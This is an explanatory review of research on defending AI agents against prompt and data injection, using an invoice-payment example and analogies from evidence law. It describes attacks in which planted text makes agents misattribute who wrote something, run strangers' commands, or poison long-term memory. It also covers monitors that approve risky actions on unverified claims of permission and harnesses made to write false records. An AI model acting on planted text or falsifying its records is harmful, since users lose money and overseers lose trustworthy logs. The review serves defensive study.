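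The score did become more attack-like, on average, when the researchers replaced the permitted action with an unauthorized one, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. But the harmless change of source moved the score even further on average. A threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25.0% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

These results apply only to CausalArmor's measurement, which the researchers rebuilt from the published description because the code wasn't available. The 24 cases don't test what happens after an action is flagged, and a legitimate payment might still go through if the cleaning step kept the account number. Because the cases were constructed, they also don't show how often the problem occurs in real use.

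In tests of its released code, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of 240 attempts with permitted actions and 36.3% of 240 attempts with unauthorized ones. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the tests don't show that AttriGuard treats permitted actions worse, but they give no sign that it can tell the two apart. Ahad and colleagues traced the result to the exact-match step. Of the unauthorized calls, 57.5% matched the rerun exactly and ran without reaching the judge, compared with 29.2% of the permitted calls. The judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorized calls that reached it than of the permitted ones, but fewer unauthorized calls reached it.

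AttriGuard looked better when agents could carry on after a block. On 14 natural tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. The researchers had predicted that the defence would also reduce how often users got the outcomes they had authorized, but it didn't. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks of unauthorized actions, but after none of the nine blocks of permitted actions.

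They also found that, after certain blocks, the version of AttriGuard they tested could skip its usual check on the next group of calls. Of 168 consequential calls made with the defence on, 18 ran without that check, and two of those had the unauthorized effect. This shows that a gate has to keep working after it intervenes, but the fault is in one implementation and is not an argument against causal tests.

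### What the defences leave out

The designers of these systems had already limited their claims, which answers part of the objection. The rewriting used by He and colleagues is supposed to remove commands and leave facts, so it doesn't treat all influence as suspicious. Alice's account number should have the same effect after rewriting as before. In principle this is a better test than deleting the whole tool result, although the 47.1% block rate suggests it is hard to carry out reliably.

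They also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action or critical argument that the attacker wants, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 AgentDojo attack cases for reasons like this or because the attack needed no tool call. They still cover partial delegation. In their example, a user tells the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of the two gets the email, but text that makes the agent email Carol is an attack.

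By this standard, a swapped account number on the invoice is probably outside AttriGuard's scope, because the user has let the email determine where the money goes. He et al. say the attribution is not wrong in such cases, but it cannot verify whether the content is authentic. This is a reasonable limit for a defence against injected commands, but a payment agent needs some other check on the account number.

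The MELON paper defends its false alarms on similar grounds. The argument is convincing for a to-do list on a website, where the user hasn't seen the individual tasks, but less convincing for a request to pay a particular invoice, because the user has already decided on the payment and only the details come from outside.

Kim and colleagues describe CausalArmor as one layer of a larger defence and recommend that users confirm high-risk actions. It flags an action when an untrusted passage outweighs the user's request, not merely when the request gives weak support. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since moving Alice's account number changed that comparison. A stronger reply is that CausalArmor responds to a flag by cleaning the untrusted text and trying again, so a false alarm may only delay the task. In attack-free tests, an agent with CausalArmor took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as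 an undefended one.

Influence therefore seems more useful for choosing which actions to examine than for deciding whether to allow them. Ahad and colleagues recommend checking authority separately. For the invoice, a high influence score could prompt the gate to look up the supplier's account in the vendor register. That check would catch the swapped number and let the legitimate payment through.

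### PROVISO chooses between two actions

PROVISO, the trained controller that labels text as coming from trusted or external sources, uses provenance without trying to measure what caused an action. Yan and colleagues argue that most defences judge an action in isolation, although blocking it also has a cost, such as an unpaid invoice. PROVISO compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of completing the task. It estimates a value $\hat V$ for each action $a$ in a situation $x$ and chooses

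$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\hat V(x,a) - \tau_a\right]$$

The value is a prediction of whether the outcome will be both safe and useful. The adjustment $\tau_a$ controls how readily PROVISO departs from the agent's proposal, and the developers choose it using development data (examples set aside for tuning). Suppose PROVISO gives a value of 0.1 to making both payments in the invoice example and 0.9 to paying only the $840. With no adjustment, it chooses the single payment, so the attack fails and the supplier still gets paid.

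In AgentDojo tests with Gemma 4 31B, PROVISO reduced the attack success rate to 0.28% and completed 85.4% of user tasks under attack. SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, completed 83.4% but let 3.46% of attacks succeed. However, PROVISO could run both candidate courses of action in a copy of the environment before choosing one. A real payment agent would lack this advantage, because a company can't usually make a working copy of its bank's systems.

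The AgentDojo result is also weak evidence for the provenance labels, because the external text entered PROVISO's memory as part of the two candidate courses of action, without a separate label. A smaller payment experiment is more informative. The user authorized an invoice, and the records the agent read disagreed with it in a quarter of cases. PROVISO normally goes through its labeled sources twice, so that it can detect a mismatch and then trace where it came from. Without the second pass, the share of useful outcomes fell from 88.5% to 78.5%. The drop was about 13 percentage points larger when trusted and external information conflicted than when they agreed. Unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4% either way.

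Yan and colleagues trained a separate controller for each benchmark, using examples with known outcomes, and did not test attacks designed to beat PROVISO. In their invoice example, the user names the payee's account, which gives the controller something trusted to compare with the invoice. The controller could not make that comparison if the account number appeared only in the supplier's email.

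## What if the label of origin is forged or lost?

A provenance gate will make wrong decisions if its labels are wrong. An attacker may get planted text attributed to a trusted source, or an agent may drop the label when it summarizes the text or saves it to memory. In the most reliable remedies, ordinary software rather than the model assigns each label when the data arrives, and something other than the agent keeps the record. These remedies still depend on the first label being right, and a correctly labeled statement can still be false.

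### How a court decides that a document is genuine

A party who offers a document in an American court has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(a) requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of this. According to the drafters' notes in *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), the lower standard of Rule 104(b) applies, so the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the document genuine.

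In *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017) use a hypothetical discrimination case to show how low this threshold is. An employee offers an email in which her supervisor apparently tells her that women can't sell the company's products. The email came from his work address on a day he was in the office, is signed with his name, and concerns a subject he knew about. If his lawyer objects only that anyone could have used his unlocked computer, the judge should admit the email and leave that argument for the jury. In a second version, five colleagues will testify that he was in a meeting on another floor at the time, where phones were banned. The judge should still let the jury see the email if a reasonable jury could believe either side, but should tell jurors to disregard it if they conclude that he didn't write it.

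Grimm, a federal judge, and his co-authors expect that a party willing to spend the money will rarely fail to authenticate digital evidence. They argue that nobody could ever authenticate any if "it might have been hacked" were a sufficient objection. One or two signs are usually enough, such as a known email address, a nickname, or a reference to facts that few people know. Similarly, under FindLaw's *Massachusetts Guide to Evidence 2025 Edition* (2025), "confirming circumstances" can be enough to authenticate a digital message, without an expert or proof that nobody else had access.

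A bare claim of identity is not enough, however. The drafters' notes give the example of a telephone caller who states a name. The party offering the conversation as evidence needs something more to show who was speaking, such as a familiar voice or knowledge that only that person would have.

Rule 902 lists items that need no outside proof that they are genuine, including sealed public documents, newspapers and trade labels on goods. According to the rule's notes, many of these are on the list because they are unlikely to be forged. Forging a public seal is a crime that is fairly easy to detect, and trademark infringement carries serious penalties. By contrast, text planted for an agent takes almost no effort to write, and its author may be impossible to find.

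In December 2017 the rule was expanded to cover electronic evidence. A party can now use a certificate to authenticate records from an electronic system, such as a building's entry log, or a digital copy of a phone or hard drive (Joseph, *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*). For system records, a qualified person must certify that the system "produces an accurate result" (rule text quoted in *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*). The other side can still dispute authenticity.

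Some objects, such as bags of white powder, look too alike for their appearance to show where they came from. For seized narcotics, the drafters' notes describe testimony that accounts for the drugs from seizure to trial, including their time in the laboratory. Lawyers call this a chain of custody, and it guards against substitution and tampering. A provenance label that stays with a piece of data serves a similar purpose.

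A genuine document can still be false. A digital signature may prove that the supplier in the invoice example sent the email, but the supplier may have billed for goods it never delivered. According to the notes, authentication does not guarantee admission, because the hearsay rule may still exclude the document. Grimm and colleagues add that a company's emails don't automatically qualify as business records, and that many are too casual and irregular to qualify. In *Standing, Not Truth*, a model wrongly treated a valid signature as support for a false claim.

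Courts can tolerate the low threshold because the other side can present contrary evidence before the jury decides. A payment agent has no such later stage, which is a reason for its gate to require stronger proof of origin than a court would.

### When an agent misreads who wrote something

Agents rely on labels such as a sender's name or a commenter's role, and planted text can make a model misread them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to apply the fix a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. Anyone can comment there. The agent attributes a stranger's comment to the maintainer and runs the stranger's command on the developer's computer.

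The definition depends on what the model mistakes the planted text for. Let $I$ be the instructions from the developer and the user, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data, and $A$ the attacker's text, which is always somewhere inside $D_U$. In instruction injection, the model $M$ behaves almost as if $A$ were part of the instructions:

$$M(I,\, D_T,\, D_U + A) \approx M(I + A,\, D_T,\, D_U)$$

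In data injection, it behaves almost as if $A$ were part of the trusted data:

$$M(I,\, D_T,\, D_U + A) \approx M(I,\, D_T + A,\, D_U)$$

Trusted data here is data the tool itself generates, such as the sender field that a mail service fills in. The body of the email is untrusted. Suppose the user tells the invoice assistant to pay only bills from the supplier's address. In a data injection attack, the assistant mistakes a stranger's email for one from the supplier and pays the bill. The assistant is still attempting the user's task, so a filter for commands or departures from that task has little to detect.

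Choi and colleagues demonstrated attacks on these products:

| Product | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Clicked a button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now", while summarizing product reviews |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Ran a stranger's command as the maintainer's recommendation |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Merged a malicious code change after "reviewing" a harmless one that did not exist |
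| ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email | Named the wrong person as the sender |
| Claude Code, connected to Slack | Attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator |

Asking the user for approval didn't prevent the attacks. Claude Code's request described the attacker's package as the one the maintainer had suggested, because the agent had concluded this. Claude in Chrome's request didn't identify the button to be clicked. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the clicking attack because it assigns random identifiers to page elements, which an attacker can't easily predict.

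The researchers reported the flaws to all four vendors before submitting the paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. The paper records no fixes by these vendors.

### Why most defences miss it

Choi and colleagues tested how often models misread planted text by asking six models simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The models were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all dating from the second half of 2025. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the results were in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% of cases when they were descriptions of web pages.

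They then added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2, with and without defences:

| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Classifier for planted instructions (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Check that actions fit the user's task (AlignmentCheck) | 45.4% |
| Planning before reading (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% |
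| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% |
| Written limits on tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

The benchmark's 935 instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in any of these setups. The gap between instruction and data injections is partly due to the age of the attacks. Instruction injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an added defence, probably because developers have trained models against similar attacks for years. The data injections were new, and the researchers had written them to exploit this weakness. Some successful attacks produced wrong answers to the user rather than harmful actions.

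The classifier detected none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck sent 14 of them to a human reviewer but gave the real reason for only one, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

CaMeL's protection depends on the label staying attached to the data. With its normal policies, CaMeL did hardly better than with none, which Choi and colleagues traced to a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software failed to copy the "untrusted" label to that value, so the policy check let it through. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

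Random codes interfere much less with the agent's work, and it still completed 83.3% of tasks. Each field name gets a code that the attacker doesn't know, so the model can distinguish a real "sender" field from an imitation. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent then included in a total.

In the attack on coding agents, the comment tool returned the right author for every comment, but the model misread the result. A gate would therefore get the right name if it took the sender directly from the mail software, but would repeat the model's mistake if it relied on the agent's account of who sent the email. Like the caller who states a name, the text in these attacks makes a claim about its own origin that should be given no weight, but a model that reads the claim together with the real label may confuse the two.

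### Claims that gain credibility on the way

A claim can also lose its origin without any forgery. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, a conceptual paper with no experiments, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) call this problem semantic laundering. It happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as strongly supported, although nothing happened at the boundary to justify the change. Only a new observation, or an inference rule independently established as correct, would justify it.

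In their example, an agent calls a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model. The tool returns "High risk", and the software stores the answer as an observation, as it would a sensor reading. Similarly, when one model writes an analysis and another labels it correct, the system may mark the analysis as validated even though neither model has received any new information.

Romanchuk and Bondar would prevent this by sorting tools into those that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries, those that compute something from observations, and those that generate claims. The system would never count a generated claim as an observation. This rule is sensible when a language model's output is presented as expert opinion, but it treats database queries as more trustworthy than they are. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agent platform, the stranger's text came from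 the customer database, so a query could report the database's contents accurately and still return what a stranger wrote.

The paper's main theorem is that circular justification is inevitable in agents of the usual design. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that the system accepts output from every kind of tool as an observation.

### When the word "unverified" disappears

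Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when a claim survives but the warning attached to it does not. The experiments use a monitor, which is a language model that reads a proposed action and a note about it, then approves or refuses. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a data dashboard. One version of the note reports another agent's assertion that the action is authorized and marks it as unverified. Another version just states that the action is authorized. The table gives approval rates for six of the eleven monitors:

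| Monitor | No claim of permission | Claim marked "unverified" | Same claim, no warning | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

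Without the warning, all of these monitors treated a bare claim of permission almost the same as a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B did so almost as much even with the warning. It refused nearly every action when the note made no claim of permission and approved nearly every action when the note contained an explicitly unverified one.

The shorter note also omits which agent made the claim, so the two notes differ by more than one word. But attribution alone doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for marking a claim as unverified. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of risky actions when the note marked the claim as unverified and 87% when it only said the requester had reported the claim. In *Standing, Not Truth*, naming the publisher of a false claim didn't help either.

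Ordinary processing can remove the warning without an attacker. Hu had five models summarize such notes and five compress them for storage in memory, and two other models judged the results. The summaries lost the warning's meaning 10–13% of the time, and the memory notes lost it 36–90%. In a full chain of summarizer, memory and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

With the warning in place, however, the monitors also refused 47% to 100% of safe requests in that test. The warning made them more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe, without making them good at telling the two apart. Losing it reversed that effect.

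Hu also tried a better summarizer, which kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, but the two monitors in this test still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. Typical summaries stated in the main clause that the action was authorized and only at the end that verification was unavailable. The monitors apparently didn't connect the missing verification to the claim of authorization. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims solved the problem for two Qwen models, made it worse for a smaller one, and caused Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

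Most of these models are small or old, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems. Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status in a separate field that stays attached to the claim, but did not build such a system.

A chain like this resembles hearsay within hearsay, where each statement needs its own ground for admission, though Hu doesn't make the comparison. A court can apply that rule only if it knows there is a chain, which a lawyer can find out by asking a witness, "Who told you that?" Hu's monitor receives a single, confidently worded sentence, with no sign that it began as someone's unverified assertion.

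### Memory that keeps its origin

Long-term memory makes the problem worse because weeks may pass between reading the text and acting on it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page containing a request to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the request as a note in its own words. Much later, the user mentions backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list.

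Louck identifies three ways that information about planted text's untrusted origin can be lost. The agent may summarize the text, as in this example. A trusted tool may repeat it, making it look like the tool's own output. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that it seems well supported. A defence is vulnerable to all three if it judges a memory by its wording, or by a record of its sources that summarizing can break.

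Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each item when the agent saves it, based on the channel it arrived through and never on its content. Information from the user or an authenticated tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform an answer, and untrusted material can't support an action. As under the join rule, anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, even if it comes out of a trusted tool.

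Before a consequential action $a$, the gate looks at the value that matters most, such as the payee. Let $U$ be the set of untrusted memories behind that value, and $C$ the set of independent trusted sources that confirm it. The rule is

$$\text{allow } a \iff U = \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ |C| \ge 2 \ \text{ or the user has just authorized } a$$

Suppose the assistant saves a supplier's account number from an email on Monday and needs it for a payment on Tuesday. If the vendor register and the bank both confirm the number, the payment goes ahead. If only the register confirms it, the user has to approve the payment. That approval works once, for one payee and one amount, so an attacker can't reuse it or change the payee afterwards. Ten web pages repeating the number would make no difference, since none of them is a trusted source.

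Two confirmations are a lot to require for an $840 invoice, but Louck requires them because one trusted source might itself be compromised. The sources also have to be independent. A register that copied the account number from the supplier's email last year provides no independent confirmation.

In tests with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against other kinds of defence and never against TMA-NM. Agents using TMA-NM also completed all the legitimate tasks. But Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, and the benchmark's legitimate tasks include the trusted confirmation that the rule requires. An agent whose user has no vendor register would need to ask for approval far more often.

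Louck also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to test the rule on a small version with three memory slots and at most two sessions. None of the 3,270 reachable states broke the security property. When Louck switched off the labelling of information as it is saved, the checker found a successful attack. A further argument extends the result to memories of any size, but part of it was done by hand.

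All these guarantees depend on the software identifying the channel correctly, and the threat model excludes attackers who can forge that label. That assumption is reasonable when authenticated connections identify the tools. But software can also lose a label through a programming error, as happened in CaMeL.

### Who writes the record?

When an agent's payment goes wrong, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read and did. The harness, the software that runs the agent and its tools, normally writes that record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing agents and finds that few report any protection against tampering with the record. It also distinguishes between recording what influenced an action and what supported it, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

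In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't there can check such a record. They named the benchmark after the courtroom rule, which they summarize as the idea that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. They call a record "hearsay" if its only support comes from the software that wrote it.

The analogy to evidence law is loose, since a court might well admit a harness's log, either as a business record or because a machine's output isn't a person's statement. The rule on certified electronic records is closer to the concern here, because it would require someone to certify that the harness produces an accurate result.

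None of the sixteen agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same result for fifteen of them and partial credit to the other.

A seal is the obvious protection, but it only detects changes made after a record is written. In a hash chain, for example, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The seal verified on all 28, as intended, because nobody had changed the records after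 the harness wrote them.

Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs were missing calls, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

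Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. The researchers made one change in each of 115 records and asked three models whether each record was altered. Two models caught 49% of the altered records. The third caught 85%, but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The models were much better at working out what had gone wrong in a run, succeeding 74% to 91% of the time. But they overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

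### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' solution is a ledger that the harness can't write to. A separate process records everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. Ordinary code then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness left out any entry that appears only in the ledger, and it added or changed any entry that appears only in its own record.

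In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before creating any of the records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported missing calls in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent really had omitted them. In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records when the researchers allowed only the exceptions they had named in advance. Adding further exceptions reduced that to one.

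They also had a model that was given the rules try to add false entries. It succeeded 35 times by reusing genuine sentences from the same record, because the check only tested whether a sentence appeared in the ledger. After a one-line fix that let each ledger entry match only once, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

A harness could also falsify the information it gives the model, for instance by reporting that a failed test had passed. The false report would then appear in both accounts of the conversation. In 11 runs where this happened, the ledger's separate record of the test program showed the failure.

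The evidence covers only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. It also depends on the ledger's operator being honest, although the researchers checked one set of 708 model calls against the model provider's own copies and found no differences.

The ledger is for audits after the fact and doesn't gate actions. It would help to establish that the invoice assistant had received a planted email and made a second payment, but the money would already be gone. It also can't show whether an email is true, because if the supplier's message contains a false claim, both accounts will contain it and still match.

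### What a signed log can't prove

Regulation makes it more pressing to decide who writes the record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses and in August 2028 for certain products. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them.

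In their invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm one message to a press address. But the firm's policy requires a grant, a permission from a separate authorization server to send specific attachments to a specific recipient. The server has no grant for this email. If the server's record is complete, this email disproves the claim that all the emails followed the policy.

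Proving the claim is much harder. Suppose the agent sent three approved emails and its signed log lists all three. If it had also sent a fourth without approval and left it out, the log would be identical and its signatures would still verify, so no method that relies on the log alone can tell the two cases apart. An auditor needs a separate record, such as a list kept by a mail gateway that every external message must pass through.

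Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway in their example also check for a grant before delivering each email. The gateway, which keeps the independent record, could then stop an unapproved message from leaving the firm.

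## When may an agent act on untrusted information anyway?

An agent can reasonably act on untrusted information when someone with authority has permitted that kind of action and a source the attacker doesn't control confirms the fact the action depends on. The harder the action is to undo, the stronger the confirmation should be. Published systems enforce parts of this rule, but they all need a second source. For example, if an account number appears only in a supplier's email, checking the email can't confirm it.

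An agent often has to act on untrusted information. The invoice assistant, for example, has to get the account number from somewhere. Information-flow systems allow this through endorsement, but someone still has to decide what justifies an endorsement. Police officers face a similar decision when a stranger calls with a tip.

### The two-part test for tips, and its replacement

The rules on tips to police are probably the part of American law closest to an action gate. They determine whether an officer may stop or search someone, so they belong to criminal procedure rather than the law of trial evidence. Like an agent reading a new email, the officer often has a claim from someone nobody can question and has to decide whether to act on it. This comparison is only meant to help explain the problem and doesn't come from the papers on agents.

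In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), Houston police officers swore that they had "reliable information from a credible person" that there was heroin in a home. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough to support a search warrant. The magistrate deciding whether to issue the warrant needed to know some of the facts behind the informant's conclusion (the basis of knowledge) and some of the officers' reasons for thinking the informant credible or the information reliable.

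In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to an informant's tip about a suspected bookmaker. The FBI had seen the suspect visit an apartment with two telephones, and the informant had given the numbers of both. The Court still held the warrant invalid, because the application gave no reason to think the informant reliable and didn't explain how the informant knew about the gambling.

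Some lower courts then required each part to be met separately, so even great strength on one could not make up for weakness on the other. An Illinois court invalidated a warrant based on a report from a proven informant who had seen what looked like cocaine, because nothing showed how the informant could tell it from sugar or salt.

The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the two-part test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in a Chicago suburb had received an anonymous letter saying that a woman would drive to Florida on May 3, and that her husband would fly down a few days later and drive back with a trunk full of drugs. Officers confirmed that he flew to Florida, stayed overnight in a room registered in his wife's name, and headed north by car the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

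The Court was inclined to agree that the letter alone was not enough, since it gave almost no reason to think its author was honest or well informed. But the Court held that a magistrate should decide from the totality of the circumstances whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. Strength in one respect can then offset weakness in another. The letter was even wrong on one point, since the wife came back in the car instead of flying home as it had predicted.

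The Court wanted a flexible standard partly because officers write warrant applications in a hurry, many of the people who issue warrants aren't lawyers, and anonymous tips could seldom pass a strict test. These reasons don't carry over well to agents. Software can apply a technical rule quickly, while a language model asked to weigh all the circumstances would be weighing text that an attacker may have written to influence it. The older test, which requires each element separately, is easier to code and harder to get past with persuasive text.

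### What confirmed details are worth

Three later cases concern brief stops, which require less justification than a search warrant. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller said that a named woman would carry drugs from a particular apartment to a particular motel, leaving at a particular time in a brown station wagon with a broken taillight. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the tip, once police had corroborated it, justified stopping her car. Few people would have known her plans, so a caller who did could plausibly also know about the drugs.

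In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers searched someone who fitted the description, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The tip contained no prediction that police could use to test the caller's knowledge. It had to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", and an accurate description of the suspect's shirt was not evidence that he had a gun.

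*Navarette v. California* is harder to reconcile with that reasoning. A 911 caller reported that a pickup had run her off the road, and gave its licence plate. An officer found the truck about 19 miles further along the highway, followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) upheld the stop by five votes to four. The majority relied on three things: the caller claimed first-hand knowledge, she seemed to have called soon after the incident, and 911 calls can be recorded and traced, which should discourage false reports.

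Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that everyone who saw the truck could have described it and said where it was heading, and that the caller's claim to have witnessed the incident did not show that it happened. This is the better argument for an agent designer, since an attacker can easily claim first-hand knowledge. The majority's point about traceable calls is more useful, but only if the sender of an email faces a similar risk of being identified.

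Confirming innocent details proves little when a liar could have supplied them just as easily, but it proves more when few people could have known them. In *Gates*, the confirmed details were all innocent, but the Court thought the writer had probably learned the travel plans from the couple or from someone they trusted.

If only the supplier and the user know the order number, finding it in the invoice email is good evidence that the supplier sent the email. But it is almost no evidence if an attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox, copied a real invoice and changed the account number. An agent could then confirm the order number, the delivery date and the $840 total, and still pay the attacker. Like the gun in *J.L.*, the account number is the one detail that matters, and nobody has confirmed it.

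### More support for more serious actions

The more intrusive a police action is, the more support it requires. An officer needs "reasonable suspicion" for a brief stop and probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court described the first standard as obviously lower in *Navarette v. California* (2014), and it noted in *White* that a tip too weak for an arrest or a warrant can still justify a stop.

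A similar scale makes sense for agents. An unverified email is enough reason to look up the supplier in a register or prepare a draft payment, because neither does much harm if the email is false. Sending the money needs stronger evidence. A gate that applied one standard to all these steps would either block harmless research or allow payments on too little evidence.

A tip doesn't need less support just because it is more alarming. In *J.L.*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create an exception for tips about guns, although it left open whether a report of someone carrying a bomb might justify a search without any showing of reliability. An agent has even more reason to avoid this kind of exception. An attacker can write "Pay within the hour or we cancel the contract" as easily as any other sentence, so if a gate relaxed its standard for urgent requests, attackers would soon make their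 requests urgent.

### Certificates for the facts behind an action

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a gate that requires evidence for each fact an action depends on. The system, evidence-carrying agents (ECA), is for agents that work from screenshots, documents and web pages. Such an agent may act on a false belief even if it follows no planted command, for instance by misreading a field on an invoice. ECA treats everything the model writes as "inadmissible evidence". The term comes from evidence law, but the design draws more on information-flow control.

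Each type of action has a list of required facts. Before an agent can send an email, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the content must match what the user intended, and any attachment must be allowed. Separate programs called verifiers check these facts and issue certificates, which record the value, where it came from, how far to trust it and which verifier checked it. One verifier reads a web page's code, another the text in a screenshot, and another the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers supply to screen readers.

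Ordinary code then allows the action only if every fact has a good enough certificate. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or lacks the required provenance. If the evidence is merely incomplete and the action is reversible, the code asks the user. This is closer to the old two-part test than to *Gates*, because strong evidence for one fact cannot make up for a missing certificate for another.

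The paper bounds the chance that an unsupported claim changes the gate's decision on an action $a$ to "allow":

$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}] \le \delta_{\text{schema}}(a) + \delta_{\text{impl}}(a) + \sum_{p} \epsilon_p$$

Here $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, $\delta_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that a programming fault lets the action bypass the gate, and $\epsilon_p$ is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies an unsupported fact $p$. A developer can use the formula to see which probabilities to measure, but it doesn't make any of them small.

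Using several verifiers can reduce the last term. When $m$ verifiers check the same fact and all have to accept it, the bound on their combined error is

$$\epsilon_p^{\text{AND}} \le \epsilon_p^{(1)} \times \epsilon_p^{(2)} \times \dots \times \epsilon_p^{(m)}$$

If two verifiers each wrongly accept 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.25% of the time. The paper assumes pairwise independence, which is enough for two verifiers but not for three. Three verifiers with 10% error rates could be independent in every pair and still all fail together 1% of the time, ten times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their error rates.

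The gate also accepts a fact when some verifiers report nothing, as long as at least one marks it as trusted and none marks it as untrusted. The formula then covers only the verifiers that reported, so an attacker can benefit from stopping a verifier from reporting as well as from fooling one.

### How well the certificates worked

Zhang and colleagues first attacked the verifiers directly, and 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the gate. After they made four fixes, none of 1,700 did. Four kinds of attack still fooled the accessibility verifier every time, but the gate blocked all 400 attempts, which is good evidence that a second channel can help.

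On 200 constructed tasks, the whole system allowed none of the 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 legitimate tasks. When the gate consulted only one channel, 40% of the attacks that relied on false beliefs succeeded. In a smaller test with a real browser, the system allowed none of the 85 unsafe actions. It allowed 30 of the 35 legitimate ones and referred the other five to the user.

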